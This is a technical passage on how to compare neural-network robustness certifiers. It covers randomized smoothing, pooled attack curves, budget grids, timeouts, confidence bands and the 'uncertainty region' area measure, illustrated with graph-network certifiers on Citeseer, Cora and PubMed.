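Randomized smoothing can't go on the same plot as the other certifiers without a warning, because it certifies a different model. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, describe the standard method. It starts from an ordinary classifier $f$ and defines a smoothed classifier $g$, which outputs the class that $f$ predicts most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ disturbs the input. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the method runs $f$ on many noisy copies, typically 100,000, and calculates a lower confidence bound $p$ on the probability of the leading class. If $p$ is above one half, the certified ℓ2 radius is

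$$r = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Otherwise $g$ abstains. With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. The usual settings allow a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, and the sampling count limits how large a radius the method can certify.

The certificate covers only $g$. An input can be far from every decision boundary of $g$ and still be close to a boundary of $f$. The two models also differ on unaltered inputs. Nandi and colleagues report that, with the standard method on CIFAR-10, the smoothed model correctly classifies 77.64% of unaltered images at σ = 0.25, 64.19% at σ = 0.5 and 45.90% at σ = 1. Chen and colleagues left smoothing methods out of their comparison because the guarantees are probabilistic and apply to a modified version of the network.

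Someone choosing a model and certifier together can still compare a smoothed model with an ordinary one. Nandi and colleagues propose tuning the noise until the competing systems have the same accuracy on unaltered inputs, then comparing their radii. Researchers usually compare smoothing methods at equal σ, which can mean comparing a more accurate model with smaller radii to a less accurate one with larger radii. Even for a single network, the σ used in training may not be the best one for smoothing. When Nandi and colleagues trained a network at σ = 1, smoothing it at 0.8 instead of 1 raised accuracy to 47.00% and the average certified radius from 0.492 to 0.531.

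### The attack

A counterexample is a fact about the model, so it limits what any certifier can prove about that input. The simplest fair comparison therefore uses one surviving curve for all the certifiers. An input counts as broken at a given budget if any attack has changed the model's output at that budget or a smaller one. Because the certifiers share this curve, the one with the higher certified share at a given budget has a smaller undecided share by the same number of points.

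In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend pooling attacks input by input in this way when comparing defended models. Without pooling, a comparison may show only that one defence does better against one attack and a second does better against another, a result they consider useless.

Pooling also provides a check on the certifiers. For every input, the smallest budget at which any attack succeeds has to be larger than every certifier's radius. If it isn't, either a certifier is unsound or the attack and the certifier define the budget slightly differently.

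Some papers present a certifier together with its own search for counterexamples. An evaluator who wants to judge the pair should report the certifier's bound and the search's bound separately, because a change in one can look like a change in the other. Chen and colleagues found a problem in the original code for Zügner and Günnemann's method that made its upper bound imprecise. Fixing it cut the undecided share, summed over budgets up to 50, by 45% on Citeseer, 28% on Cora and 39% on PubMed. The certified shares did not change, but a reader who saw only the undecided totals might have concluded that the certifier had become much tighter.

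The attack also has to be strong enough that its failures are evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on the attack used in training, since the model may have overfitted to it. They report that ten or more random starting points work well, and suggest doubling the number of iterations to see whether the success rate still rises. A gradient-free attack should rarely succeed on inputs where a gradient-based attack fails. If it often does, the model's gradients are probably masked, and the surviving curve is too high.

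### The range and the grid

Evaluators should fix the range of budgets before anyone sees the curves. If two curves cross, someone who has seen them can choose a range that favours either certifier. The range also affects every area computed from the curves.

The best basis for a range of budgets is a threat model, which sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A threat model can also show that the usual distances are the wrong measure. In malware detection, for example, Carlini and colleagues point out that the altered program may differ greatly from the original, as long as it still works as malware.

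When no threat model sets a maximum budget, the distance between images from different classes can. Risse and colleagues found that the closest two such images are 0.27 apart under ℓ∞ in CIFAR-10 and 0.36 apart in Fashion-MNIST. Any classifier must trade accuracy for robustness once the budget reaches half that distance, because the midpoint between the two images is then an allowed version of both and can be given only one label. Risse and colleagues place the start of this trade-off too high, at roughly the full distance. Half the distance is 0.135 for CIFAR-10, or about 34/255, which is well above the usual budgets. For the traffic signs, where the closest pair is 0.07 apart, it is only about 9/255.

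These limits are approximate. They depend on a single pair of images, so a perfect classifier may do almost as well at budgets slightly above them. They also shrink as the sample grows, because a larger sample is likely to contain a closer pair. Risse and colleagues used 10,000 images for each of these datasets. Maleki and Adibi cite distances measured across the training sets of about 0.212 for CIFAR-10 and 0.737 for MNIST, compared with 0.27 and 0.88 in the smaller samples.

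The grid is the list of budgets to test within the range. For budgets that count flips or pixels, it can include every whole number. For images with 256 levels per colour, multiples of 1/255 are a natural choice. A coarser grid saves computation but leaves more uncertainty between the tested budgets. On Citeseer, the certified share of Chen and colleagues' tightest certifier falls by 65 points between one flip and ten, but by only 2.4 points between 20 and 30. Extra budgets are therefore most useful where the curve is steep. A pilot run on inputs outside the comparison can locate that region without revealing the comparison's results.

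Some papers choose a different budget for each input, which suits a test of speed but can't produce a curve. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) sets a separate ℓ∞ budget between 0 and 16/255 for each image. It runs a baseline verifier at a middle value, then lowers the budget if the verifier finds a violation or raises it if it finds a proof. This produces 690 problems, many hard enough to separate fast verifiers from slow ones. As with the tasks in VNN-COMP, the fraction a verifier solves is not a certified share.

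### Running every budget or searching for the radius

An evaluator can run the certifier on every input at every budget, or search for each input's certified radius and build the curve from the radii. With budgets from 1 to 50, the full grid takes 50 runs per input and a binary search takes at most six. Chen and colleagues' step-by-step search takes four runs for an input with a radius of 3.

Both searches assume that a certifier that fails at one budget also fails at every larger one. This can be false even if the certifier's optimiser always converges, because the certifier can approximate the network differently at different budgets.

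The method of Chen and colleagues shows how this can happen. When a ReLU unit's input could be either positive or negative, the method replaces the unit with an upper and a lower straight line. The lower line equals the input if the input's range extends at least as far above zero as below it, and is zero otherwise. This choice minimizes the area between the lines, but it does not always give the best bound for a particular node.

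Suppose the winning class's lead is 0.5 plus the output of one such unit. A ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, so the node is robust at any budget. Suppose also that one flip can move the unit's input as low as −1 or as high as 1, and two flips as low as −1.3 or as high as 1.2.

| Budget | Range of the unit's input | Lower line | Guaranteed lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | the input itself | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | not certified |
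| 2 | −1.3 to 1.2 | zero | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | certified |

The certifier fails at budget 1 and succeeds at budget 2. A step-by-step search would stop at the first failure and record a radius of 0, although the proof at budget 2 also covers budget 1. Chen and colleagues define the radius by the last budget at which the certifier succeeds, so in a case like this their algorithm would return a smaller radius than their definition gives. Time limits can cause the same problem in other certifiers.

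A search that goes wrong in this way is still sound, because it returns either zero or a budget at which the certifier succeeded. But it may underrate one certifier more than another. To check, the evaluator can run the full grid on a random subset of inputs and count how many have a failure at one budget and a success at a larger one. Finding none among 50 inputs is reassuring, though the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

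If the check finds such cases, the remedy is to run the full grid on all inputs and count an input as certified at budget $b$ if the certifier succeeds at $b$ or any larger budget. This uses only valid proofs and guarantees that the curve never rises.

### Checks on the attack curve

How to compute the surviving curve depends on the attack. Some attacks look for the smallest change that alters the output. As Carlini and colleagues explain, one run of such an attack gives the whole curve, because the evaluator can sort the inputs by the size of the change. Other attacks look for the most damaging change within a fixed budget, so the evaluator must run them at every budget or do a binary search for each input.

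An attack's success rate should never fall as the budget grows. Carlini and colleagues conclude that an attack is probably flawed if its rate does fall. This check has to use the raw results from each budget, because the success rate can't fall once the evaluator has carried every counterexample forward to the larger budgets.

They also recommend raising the budget until the attack succeeds on every input. With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so a success rate below 100% means the attack was applied incorrectly. Its failures at small budgets would then be poor evidence of robustness. For images, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is large enough for this check, because it allows any image to be turned solid grey, which leaves a classifier no better than random guessing.

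Carlini and colleagues want the horizontal axis of the published plot to extend to 100% attack success. In a comparison of certifiers, most of that plot would be empty, since the certified curves usually reach zero much earlier. A separate diagnostic plot can show the extended range, so the main plot can keep its planned range. For graphs, the diagnostic run also has to remove the local limit on feature changes at each node. Otherwise the attack may fail on some nodes however large the global budget is, because it can't change enough features at any one node.

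### Timeouts and other failures

A run that reaches its time limit leaves the input undecided at that budget unless another run settles it. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) is a good model for recording such results because it lists each CIFAR-10 image's outcome under two methods and separates "robust", "not robust", "unknown" and "timeout". For image 1, the paper's method found a proof in about 20 minutes, while the other method timed out after an hour. For image 8, the paper's method returned "unknown", but the other found a counterexample in under two seconds. For image 7, one method returned "unknown" and the other timed out, so the image remains undecided.

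Leaving timeouts out of the denominator would inflate the certified share. If a certifier proves 60 of 100 inputs robust, an attack breaks 20 and the other 20 time out, the certified share is 60%. Dropping the timeouts would raise it to 75%. The increase would be larger for slower certifiers because they time out on more inputs.

Timeouts also change the shape of the curve. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tested exact methods on a version of MNIST with image backgrounds and found fewer certified images as the budget rose from 1 to 3. The decline comes partly from the stronger attacker and partly from the time limit, because a method that can finish a proof at budget 1 can't always do so at budget 3. A published curve therefore describes a certifier under a particular time limit, and limits vary widely. *FocusBranch* allowed 30 minutes for most tasks, while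 an earlier paper on the same kind of problem allowed five hours.

The evaluator can show the effect by plotting the share of timeouts at each budget and rerunning a random sample of the timed-out cases with a much longer limit. Crashes and numerical failures belong in the undecided group too. Maleki and Adibi report that their tighter certifier often failed to converge on a subset of inputs, so it certified a smaller share than expected from its mathematics alone.

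### Budgets with two limits

When a budget has both a local and a global limit, as in the graph experiments, the certified share is a function of both limits. A proof for one pair of limits also holds for every pair in which neither limit is larger, so the monotonicity checks apply to each limit.

The surface is easiest to present as slices, each with one limit fixed. Chen and colleagues define their area measure over both limits, but compute it along one slice, with the local limit fixed and the global limit running up to 50. How much of this slice the local limit affects depends on the dataset. On Citeseer, the local limit is 37 flips, so it has no effect while the global limit is 37 or less, because the attacker could make every flip at one node. On PubMed, the local limit is 5, so it restricts the attacker once the global limit reaches 6.

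The local limit matters only when it is smaller than the global limit, and the global limit matters only when it is smaller than the total that the local limits allow. Slices are worth computing where both conditions hold, because elsewhere the surface is flat in one direction.

Certification can also become harder from one slice to the next. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, certify node predictions against added and removed edges. Their method covers models whose scores are a weighted sum of PageRank values, which measure how often a random walker on the graph visits each node. With local limits alone, their algorithm finds the exact worst case in polynomial time, so the undecided share is zero. Adding a global limit weakens the attacker but makes the problem NP-hard. They then compute a lower bound on the margin, which may leave some nodes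 undecided.

Bojchevski and Günnemann plot the certified share against the global limit for several strengths of local attack, with the exact local-only result as a dashed reference line. This is a good format to copy. An additional limit on the attacker can't make a node less robust, so a certified curve below its reference line shows that the certifier fails to certify some robust nodes.

The local limit also depends on how many edges a node has, because nodes with many edges tend to be more robust. For a node with $d$ edges, the limit is $\max(d - 11 + s, 0)$ changes, where $s$ is the attack strength. At $s = 10$, the limit is eleven changes for a node with twelve edges and zero for a node with one edge. A plot against $s$ is hard to interpret without this formula.

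Each distance needs its own comparison, and the results may disagree. Risse and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network trained with MMR + AT for ℓ2 with one trained with MMR-UNIV. The MMR + AT network was more robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, while the MMR-UNIV network was more robust at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. They also constructed two linear classifiers whose curves cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞.

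### Sampling error

A certificate applies to one input. As Carlini and colleagues note, a proof for every image in a test set guarantees nothing about any other image. A certified curve from $n$ test inputs therefore estimates the curve for the population they came from, with sampling error even though each proof is exact.

Drawing an ordinary confidence interval at each budget understates this error, because the more budgets there are, the likelier it is that at least one interval misses. A standard result in statistics, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, gives a band for the whole curve. If the inputs are independent draws, then with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ the population curve lies within

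$$\pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of the measured curve at every budget simultaneously. For 500 inputs and 95% confidence, this is √(3.69/1,000), or about 6 percentage points. It is 4.3 points for 1,000 inputs and 1.4 for 10,000. (For the five inputs in the running example, it would be 61 points.) The width doesn't depend on the number of budgets, so a finer grid carries no statistical penalty. To cover the certified and surviving curves together, the evaluator can halve α for each, which widens both bands to 6.6 points for 500 inputs.

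The band does not apply if the inputs are the whole population of interest. Chen and colleagues compare certified shares across entire citation graphs, so a statement about one of those graphs has no sampling error. A claim about other graphs would need evidence from other graphs, because the nodes of a single graph share neighbours and are not independent draws.

Separate confidence bands usually overstate the uncertainty in the difference between two certifiers. Both are tested on the same inputs, so an unusually hard sample lowers both curves. Comparing the certifiers on the inputs where they disagree accounts for this. On LP-NN, SDP-cert certified about 800 of the 1,000 test points and LP-cert about 780. Treating these as independent samples gives a difference of 2 percentage points with a 95% margin of 3.6, which is inconclusive.

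When both certifiers are tested on the same inputs, whether SDP-cert's lead could be chance depends on how much the sets of inputs they prove overlap. If SDP-cert proved every input that LP-cert did plus 20 more, the margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points and the lead would be clear. If SDP-cert alone proved 120 inputs and LP-cert alone proved 100, the margin of error would be about 2.9 percentage points and the lead could be chance. Each certifier's total is the same in both cases, so a reader needs the results for each input to tell them apart.

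Two certifiers don't necessarily certify the same inputs. Chen and colleagues found that Dual and Poly-TopK do not certify exactly the same nodes, even though their certified shares are often within a fraction of a point of each other. In the running example, certifier A has the larger radius on three of the five inputs and B on the other two.

The evaluator can use the bootstrap to put a band around the difference between two curves. Each repetition draws $n$ inputs at random from the test set, with replacement, and recomputes both curves and their difference. The draw has to keep each input's results for both certifiers and all budgets together. The evaluator repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and records the largest deviation from the original difference curve in each repetition. The half-width of the band is the value that 95% of these deviations stay within.

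## Measuring the area between the two bounds

Running two certifiers at 50 budgets produces 100 certified shares. One way to summarize each certifier's results is to measure the area between the surviving curve and its certified curve. Chen and colleagues introduced this measure for graph networks and named it the uncertainty region. The area grows when more inputs stay undecided, or when they stay undecided over more budgets, so a smaller area is better. An exact method, which always finds either a proof or a counterexample, would have an area of zero.

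### From a white band to a number

The measure developed from a type of plot in Zügner and Günnemann's 2019 paper. The horizontal axis is the global budget Q. One region shows the share of nodes with a proof of robustness, another shows the share with a counterexample, and the white band between them shows the undecided share. Zügner and Günnemann judged the band by its height, which never exceeded 30%. They took this as a sign that their certificates are often very tight.

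The area between the two bounds accounts for both the height of the band and its length, while the maximum height doesn't reflect length. A band that peaks at 30% could reach that height at two budgets and be thin everywhere else, or stay there for forty budgets. In the running example, the undecided share peaks at 40% for both certifiers, so the peak doesn't distinguish them.

Let $S(q,Q)$ be the surviving share and $C(q,Q)$ the certified share when the attacker may flip at most $q$ features at any one node and $Q$ in total. Chen and colleagues define the uncertainty region over both limits:

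$$U = \iint \big( S(q,Q) - C(q,Q) \big)\, dq\, dQ$$

In practice they fix the local limit at 1% of the features and add up the gaps at each whole-number global budget:

$$U = \sum_{Q=1}^{50} \big( S(Q) - C(Q) \big)$$

A sum can replace the integral over $Q$ exactly because an attacker can only flip a whole number of features. Both curves are therefore flat between whole numbers, and each term of the sum is the area of a strip one flip wide. Starting the sum at 1 instead of 0 doesn't change the result, since no input is undecided when the attacker can't change anything.

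Fixing the local limit discards information, but the double integral gives too much weight to small global budgets. Suppose both limits run from 1 to 50. The local limit has no effect when it is at least as large as the global one, so the undecided share at $Q = 1$ is counted 50 times, once for every value of $q$. The share at $Q = 50$ with no effective local limit is counted once. The local limit has no effect in 1,275 of the 2,500 pairs of limits, and these pairs give only 50 different values. The extra weight on small budgets is unrelated to what attackers are likely to do. The area for one fixed local limit is easier to interpret, as long as the paper states that limit.

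The area of the uncertainty region measures how much the certifier and the attack together leave undetermined, so a small area is not evidence that a model is robust. The area would be zero if a single flip were enough to break each node and the attack found all those flips. It would also be zero for a model that gives the same output for every input, if the certifier could prove it.

### Undecided budgets per input

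The area has a simple meaning for individual inputs. Let $u_i(b)$ be 1 if input $i$ is undecided at budget $b$ and 0 otherwise. The undecided share at $b$ is the average of these values over the $n$ inputs. Adding up over budgets 1 to $B$ and exchanging the order of the two sums gives

$$\sum_{b=1}^{B} \big( S(b) - C(b) \big) \;=\; \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(b) \;=\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{b=1}^{B} u_i(b)$$

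The inner sum on the right counts the budgets at which input $i$ is undecided. The area of the uncertainty region is therefore the mean number of undecided budgets per input. An area of 1.79 means that nodes have, on average, 1.79 budgets out of 50 with neither a proof of robustness nor a counterexample.

For a single input, the undecided budgets lie above its certified radius $r_i$ and below $a_i$, the first budget at which an attack succeeds, so there are $a_i - r_i - 1$ of them. If the attack never succeeds within the range, $a_i$ is $B + 1$. The certified radius is capped at $B$. The table applies this count to the running example, first over budgets 1 to 10 and then over 1 to 5.

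| Input | A, budgets 1–10 | B, budgets 1–10 | A, budgets 1–5 | B, budgets 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean (area) | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

B has the smaller area over the full range, but A's area is half of B's over the first five budgets. If the range starts at 1, A has the smaller area for every endpoint up to 7, the two tie at 8, and B has the smaller area at 9 and 10. Comparing areas requires choosing a range instead of a single budget, and that choice can also change which one comes out ahead.

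A plot of the running total, meaning the area from budget 1 up to each possible endpoint, shows how much the result depends on the endpoint. Readers can also use it to look up the area for any other range that starts at 1. If one certifier's total is lower at every endpoint, the choice of endpoint doesn't affect the ranking.

The area is a mean over inputs, so the usual methods for comparing two means on the same inputs apply. For each input, the evaluator subtracts one certifier's count of undecided budgets from the other's. In the running example, A minus B gives −2, −2, −1, 2 and 4. The mean difference is 0.2 and its standard error is 1.2, so five inputs are far too few to show which certifier would have the smaller area on new data. This calculation is simpler than computing a confidence band for the whole curve.

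The identity also holds when the budget is a distance. The area is the average gap between an input's certified radius and the distance to its nearest known counterexample, with both capped at the largest budget in the range. An evaluator who has searched for both distances on every input can compute the area without a grid of budgets.

With a grid, the shares between the tested budgets are unknown, but neither curve can rise, which limits the error. Suppose the grid divides the range into $K$ steps of equal width $h$, and the evaluator joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Within each step, each curve stays between its values at the two ends, so the error is at most $h/2$ times the combined fall of the two curves over that step. Each curve can fall by at most 1 over the whole range, so the total error is at most $h$. Dividing by the length of the range gives a maximum error of $1/K$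 in the average undecided share. This is about 6 percentage points for ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 16/255 in steps of 1/255, and 25 points for a grid of four steps, which is too much for most comparisons. The actual error is normally much smaller, and it tends to cancel when two certifiers are compared on the same grid.

A similar interpretation applies when the attacker has two or more limits. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023), a paper on attackers who must choose one altered graph for all nodes, describes a node's certificate as a set of budget vectors, each listing a limit for every kind of change. The prediction is certifiably robust for every vector in the set. For the others, its robustness is "merely unknown". Counterexamples show that the prediction is not robust for some of these vectors, and the rest form the node's undecided region. The double area is the average size of these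 regions.

### Four methods on three citation graphs

Chen and colleagues computed the area on Citeseer, Cora and PubMed for pre-trained graph networks, with global budgets from 1 to 50. They compared their own Poly-Max and Poly-TopK with two versions of Zügner and Günnemann's method. Dual-O is the original code, and Dual-F is the same code after Chen's team fixed the problem with its upper bound. Each method supplies both curves because it searches for counterexamples as well as proofs.

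The table gives the results for Citeseer. Dividing the area by 50 gives the average share of undecided nodes. Multiplying that share by the number of nodes gives the average number of undecided nodes per budget.

| Method | Area | Average undecided share | Undecided nodes at an average budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-O | 3.32 | 6.6% | 220 |
| Poly-Max | 2.24 | 4.5% | 148 |
| Dual-F | 1.81 | 3.6% | 120 |
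| Poly-TopK | 1.79 | 3.6% | 119 |

The node counts use the dataset sizes in Zügner and Günnemann's paper: 3,312 nodes for Citeseer, 2,995 for Cora-ML and 19,717 for PubMed. The corresponding table in the 2024 paper appears to swap the sizes of Cora and Citeseer. The areas don't depend on these sizes, but any conversion to a number of nodes does.

Poly-TopK has the smallest area, but only by 0.02 over Dual-F. With 3,312 nodes and 50 budgets, there are 165,600 combinations of node and budget, and that difference amounts to about 66 of them. Because the areas are rounded to two decimals, the true difference could be anywhere from about 33 to 99 combinations. On average, Poly-TopK leaves about one fewer node undecided per budget than Dual-F.

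Changing a setting within one method can affect the area more than switching between Dual-F and Poly-TopK. Zügner and Günnemann's certifier has adjustable values that determine how good its lower bound is. Any permitted values give a valid bound, so the user can either optimise them for each node or take them from a formula, which is much faster. Switching from optimised values to the formula lowered the average largest certified budget by 0.18 flips on Citeseer, 0.54 on Cora-ML and 2.3 on PubMed. If the surviving curve stayed the same, a loss of 0.18 would add about 0.18 to the Citeseer area, nine times the gap between Dual-F and Poly-TopK. Zügner and Günnemann described the loss as negligible and used the formula in the rest of their experiments, so by their standard the two methods are tied on Citeseer.

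Retraining the network on a different random selection of labelled nodes could also change the order. The curves would be different, and with a gap of 0.02 there is little reason to expect the same certifier to rank first.

The gap between Poly-TopK and Poly-Max is much larger, at 0.45 on Citeseer and 2.08 on Cora. At an average budget, Poly-Max leaves about 30 more nodes undecided on Citeseer and about 125 more on Cora. At ten flips, the gap in certified share is only 0.9 points wider on Cora than on Citeseer. However, the gap on Cora is still growing at ten flips and remains wide at 30, while the gap on Citeseer has almost closed by 30 flips. The area captures this difference because it covers all 50 budgets.

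The order of the two leading methods reverses on PubMed, where Poly-TopK has a larger area than Dual-F. Poly-TopK still certifies a larger share at all four budgets for which Chen and colleagues list it. A certifier can prove more and still have the larger area if its counterexamples come from a different search.

### Proof strength and attack strength

The area of the uncertainty region is the area under the surviving curve minus the area under the certified curve. If every certifier in a comparison uses the same surviving curve, those with larger areas under their certified curves have smaller uncertainty regions. In the running example, the area under the surviving curve is 5.8. The areas under the certified curves are 3.4 for A and 3.6 for B, so the uncertainty regions have areas of 2.4 for A and 2.2 for B.

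The results for the two Poly methods roughly fit this pattern, although Chen and colleagues gave each method its own search. Linear interpolation between the certified shares at 1, 10, 20 and 30 flips gives Poly-TopK a lead of about 0.42 in certified area on Citeseer up to budget 30. If its lead in certified share at later budgets never exceeds the lead at 30, its total lead in area over 50 budgets is between 0.42 and 0.48. The measured difference in uncertainty region is 0.45. On Cora, the same estimate is between 1.4 and 2.5, and the measured difference is 2.08. The areas under the two methods' surviving curves therefore seem nearly equal, and most of the difference between their uncertainty regions seems to come from the proofs.

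Even if a shared attack makes the uncertainty region equivalent to the certified area for ranking, one reason to compute the region is that it shows how much room for improvement is left. In the running example, B's certified area is 0.2 larger than A's, but an evaluator can't tell from this whether B is close to the best possible result. The surviving curve shows that B still leaves 2.2 budgets per input undecided, eleven times its lead over A.

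The remaining room depends on the attack, however. No attack on the running example could bring the surviving area below 4.6, because the two certifiers together have proofs for 4.6 budgets per input. At that limit, the uncertainty regions would be 1.2 for A and 1.0 for B. B's lead would still be 0.2, but its region would be 17% smaller than A's instead of 8%. A percentage reduction in the uncertainty region therefore means little without details of the attack. The absolute difference, in flips or distance, is more stable.

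Computing the region also helps when the comparison covers several networks, because subtracting the certified share from the surviving share removes part of the effect of the model's own robustness. At 12 flips, the share of nodes that Zügner and Günnemann certified was more than three times as large on Cora-ML as on Citeseer. This gap doesn't show that their certifier works far worse on Citeseer, because most Citeseer nodes have counterexamples at that budget and the undecided share is smaller there than on Cora-ML.

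The undecided share can make a certifier look better on a fragile network, because few inputs survive the attack and so few can be undecided. Of the nodes that survive, the certifier proves 72% robust on Cora-ML and about half on Citeseer, so by this measure it does better on Cora-ML after all. Comparisons between networks should include both the undecided share and the fraction of surviving nodes proved robust.

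When each certifier is paired with its own attack, the size of the uncertainty region depends on the strength of both the proofs and the attack. Comparing Poly-TopK with Dual-O alone would have shown a 46% reduction on Citeseer, from 3.32 to 1.79. But the repair that turned Dual-O into Dual-F accounts for 1.51 of the 1.53 difference, and it left Dual's certified shares unchanged. We can see this only because Chen and colleagues repaired their competitor's code and published the results of both versions.

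The PubMed reversal probably has a similar cause. Linear interpolation between the four listed budgets puts Poly-TopK's certified area up to budget 30 about 0.15 above Dual's. Poly-TopK can have the larger uncertainty region despite this lead only if its surviving area exceeds Dual-F's by even more, which would mean its search found fewer counterexamples or found them only at larger budgets. Dual could still certify more nodes at some budgets between those listed, but it would have to make up the whole deficit there, because Poly-TopK is ahead at every listed budget from 1 to 30.

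Like the Poly methods, Zügner and Günnemann's certifier takes its candidate counterexamples from the flips that lowered its bound the most, and it tests one candidate for each rival class. Changing the adjustable settings can change which flips these are, so a setting chosen to speed up the proofs may also raise or lower the surviving curve.

Trying one candidate per class is a weak attack by the standards Carlini and colleagues recommend for images. When the candidate fails for a node, there may still be a counterexample that differs from the candidate by a single flip. Some of the 119 or 120 nodes left undecided at an average budget on Citeseer could therefore be easy to attack with a longer search, but the areas alone don't show how many.

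In the running example, both certifiers use the same attack. Suppose instead that B uses its own weaker attack, which finds the first counterexample for inputs 1 to 4 one budget later than the shared attack does. B's area rises from 2.2 to 3.0 even though its proofs haven't changed, and A, still at 2.4, now ranks ahead of B over the full range.

Pooling the counterexamples from all the methods solves this problem. On PubMed, ranking the methods by uncertainty region would then give the same order as ranking them by certified area. Pooling takes almost no extra computation, because the searches have already run and checking a counterexample takes one run of the network.

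There is still a case for reporting the unpooled area, because Chen and colleagues present their method as a source of both upper and lower bounds, and someone who installs only that method will get only its counterexamples. For that user, the relevant result is how many cases the whole package leaves unsettled, but the evaluator should also report the areas under the two curves separately.

### The range and the average

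Dividing the area by the number of budgets turns it into a percentage, which is easier to read but also easier to misunderstand. An average undecided share of 3.6% does not mean that the method settles 96% of the nodes at every budget. The undecided share is usually small at small budgets, where most nodes have proofs, and at large ones, where most have counterexamples. In between it can be several times the average. Zügner and Günnemann left roughly 16% of the Citeseer nodes undecided at 12 flips, more than twice Dual-O's average of 6.6% over the 50 budgets. (The two papers' networks may differ, so the comparison is only approximate.)

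The average also falls when the range includes budgets at which the attack breaks every input. Suppose a further run of the attack in the running example breaks input 5 at budget 11. No inputs survive from there on, so budgets 11 to 20 add nothing to either area. Extending the range to 20 halves the average undecided share, from 24% to 12% for A and from 22% to 11% for B, although neither certifier has proved anything new. An author could therefore make a method look tighter by extending the range.

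Adding settled budgets to the range leaves the sums at 2.4 and 2.2, and the ranking stays the same whether the evaluator uses the sum or the average. Publishing the sum and the range along with the average therefore solves the problem. Alternatively, the evaluator can divide the sum by the area under the surviving curve instead of by the number of budgets. This gives the fraction of unbroken combinations of input and budget that have no proof, which is 41% for A and 38% for B in the running example. Budgets at which every input is broken add nothing to the numerator or the denominator.

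The sum still depends on the range of budgets if some inputs resist the attack at every budget, which can happen with a weak attack or a tight local limit. If the attack never breaks input 5 in the running example, that input stays undecided from budget 10 onwards for both certifiers. Extending the range to 20 then adds 2.0 to each area, giving 4.4 for A and 4.2 for B. The difference is still 0.2, but it looks less important next to the larger totals. With a long enough range, most of the area would come from budgets at which neither certifier proves anything.

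A range can also be too short. Zügner and Günnemann trained networks on PubMed to be robust at 12 flips, and the average largest certified budget rose from 5.8 to between 47.6 and 50.7, depending on the training method. Many nodes in such a network must have certified radii well above 50. If every budget from 60 to 90 were undecided for these nodes, a range of 1 to 50 would miss them all, and the area would make the certifier look tighter than it is. A comparison that includes both ordinary and robust networks therefore needs a range long enough for the more robust network.

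Every budget in the range counts equally toward the area. An undecided node at two flips adds as much as one at 45, although an attacker may be far more likely to make two flips. An evaluator who has a reason to choose particular weights can correct for this by weighting the budgets.

### Behind the mean

An area of 2 can mean that every input has two undecided budgets or that 4% of the inputs have 50 each and the rest have none. In the first case, the certifier is slightly loose everywhere. In the second, it fails completely on a few inputs, and finding out what those inputs have in common might be more useful. They might, for instance, be nodes with many neighbours, which give the attacker more places to make changes.

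Results can vary widely between individual inputs, as a study of a different attack shows. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) computes a lower and an upper bound on how many changes to the training data an attacker needs to alter the prediction for one chosen test point. For the Census Income dataset, the lower bound was zero for most test points but above 500 for 5% of them. Those 5% alone push the mean lower bound above 25 even though the median is zero, so the mean describes almost none of the points well.

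A histogram of undecided budgets per input shows such patterns and needs no additional runs. A histogram of the per-input differences between two certifiers is also useful. In the running example, A leaves fewer budgets undecided on three of the five inputs, but B leaves fewer on average because of its large advantage on input 5. Someone who cares about the typical input could reasonably prefer A, even over the full range.

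Some papers compare the attack and the certificate as a ratio instead of a difference. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) tested a certifier for models that predict a number, such as the angle of a rotated digit. For each of 82 test samples, it divided the distance at which a PGD attack succeeded by the certified radius. The mean ratio was 3.41 and the median 3.48, with most samples between 2 and 5. A ratio has no units, so it can be compared across datasets whose typical distances are very different. A difference of two flips is serious for a node that breaks at three but minor for one that breaks at 40, and only the ratio distinguishes these cases.

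A ratio can be infinite or undefined. In the running example, B has a certified radius of 0 on input 1, so its ratio there is infinite, and so is its mean ratio. Input 5 never breaks within the range, so it has no ratio. The regression paper had a similar problem with another 18 samples, for which the search reached its maximum distance, and left them out. These samples have the greatest distance to a known counterexample, so leaving them out lowered the mean ratio and made the certifier look tighter, unless their certified radii were also unusually large.

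The uncertainty region can include every input. An input with a certified radius of 0 adds all the budgets up to its first counterexample, and an input with no counterexample adds those from its certified radius to the end of the range. The second amount depends on where the range ends, but the evaluator can state that endpoint, whereas a reader can't reconstruct the ratios of omitted samples.

The uncertainty region does not seem to be widely used. Chen and colleagues published a journal version of their paper in 2026, but other certifier comparisons that use the measure are hard to find. *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026), a review of ten years of work on networks that are certifiable by design, still described robust accuracy at one fixed radius as "the metric used throughout the literature". The computation required may be part of the reason. The networks in that review provide a certified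 radius for each input without a separate verifier, so their certified curve takes little extra work. The surviving curve still requires an attack on every input, and with a shared attack it would not change the ranking of the certifiers.

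## Measuring the area under the certified curve

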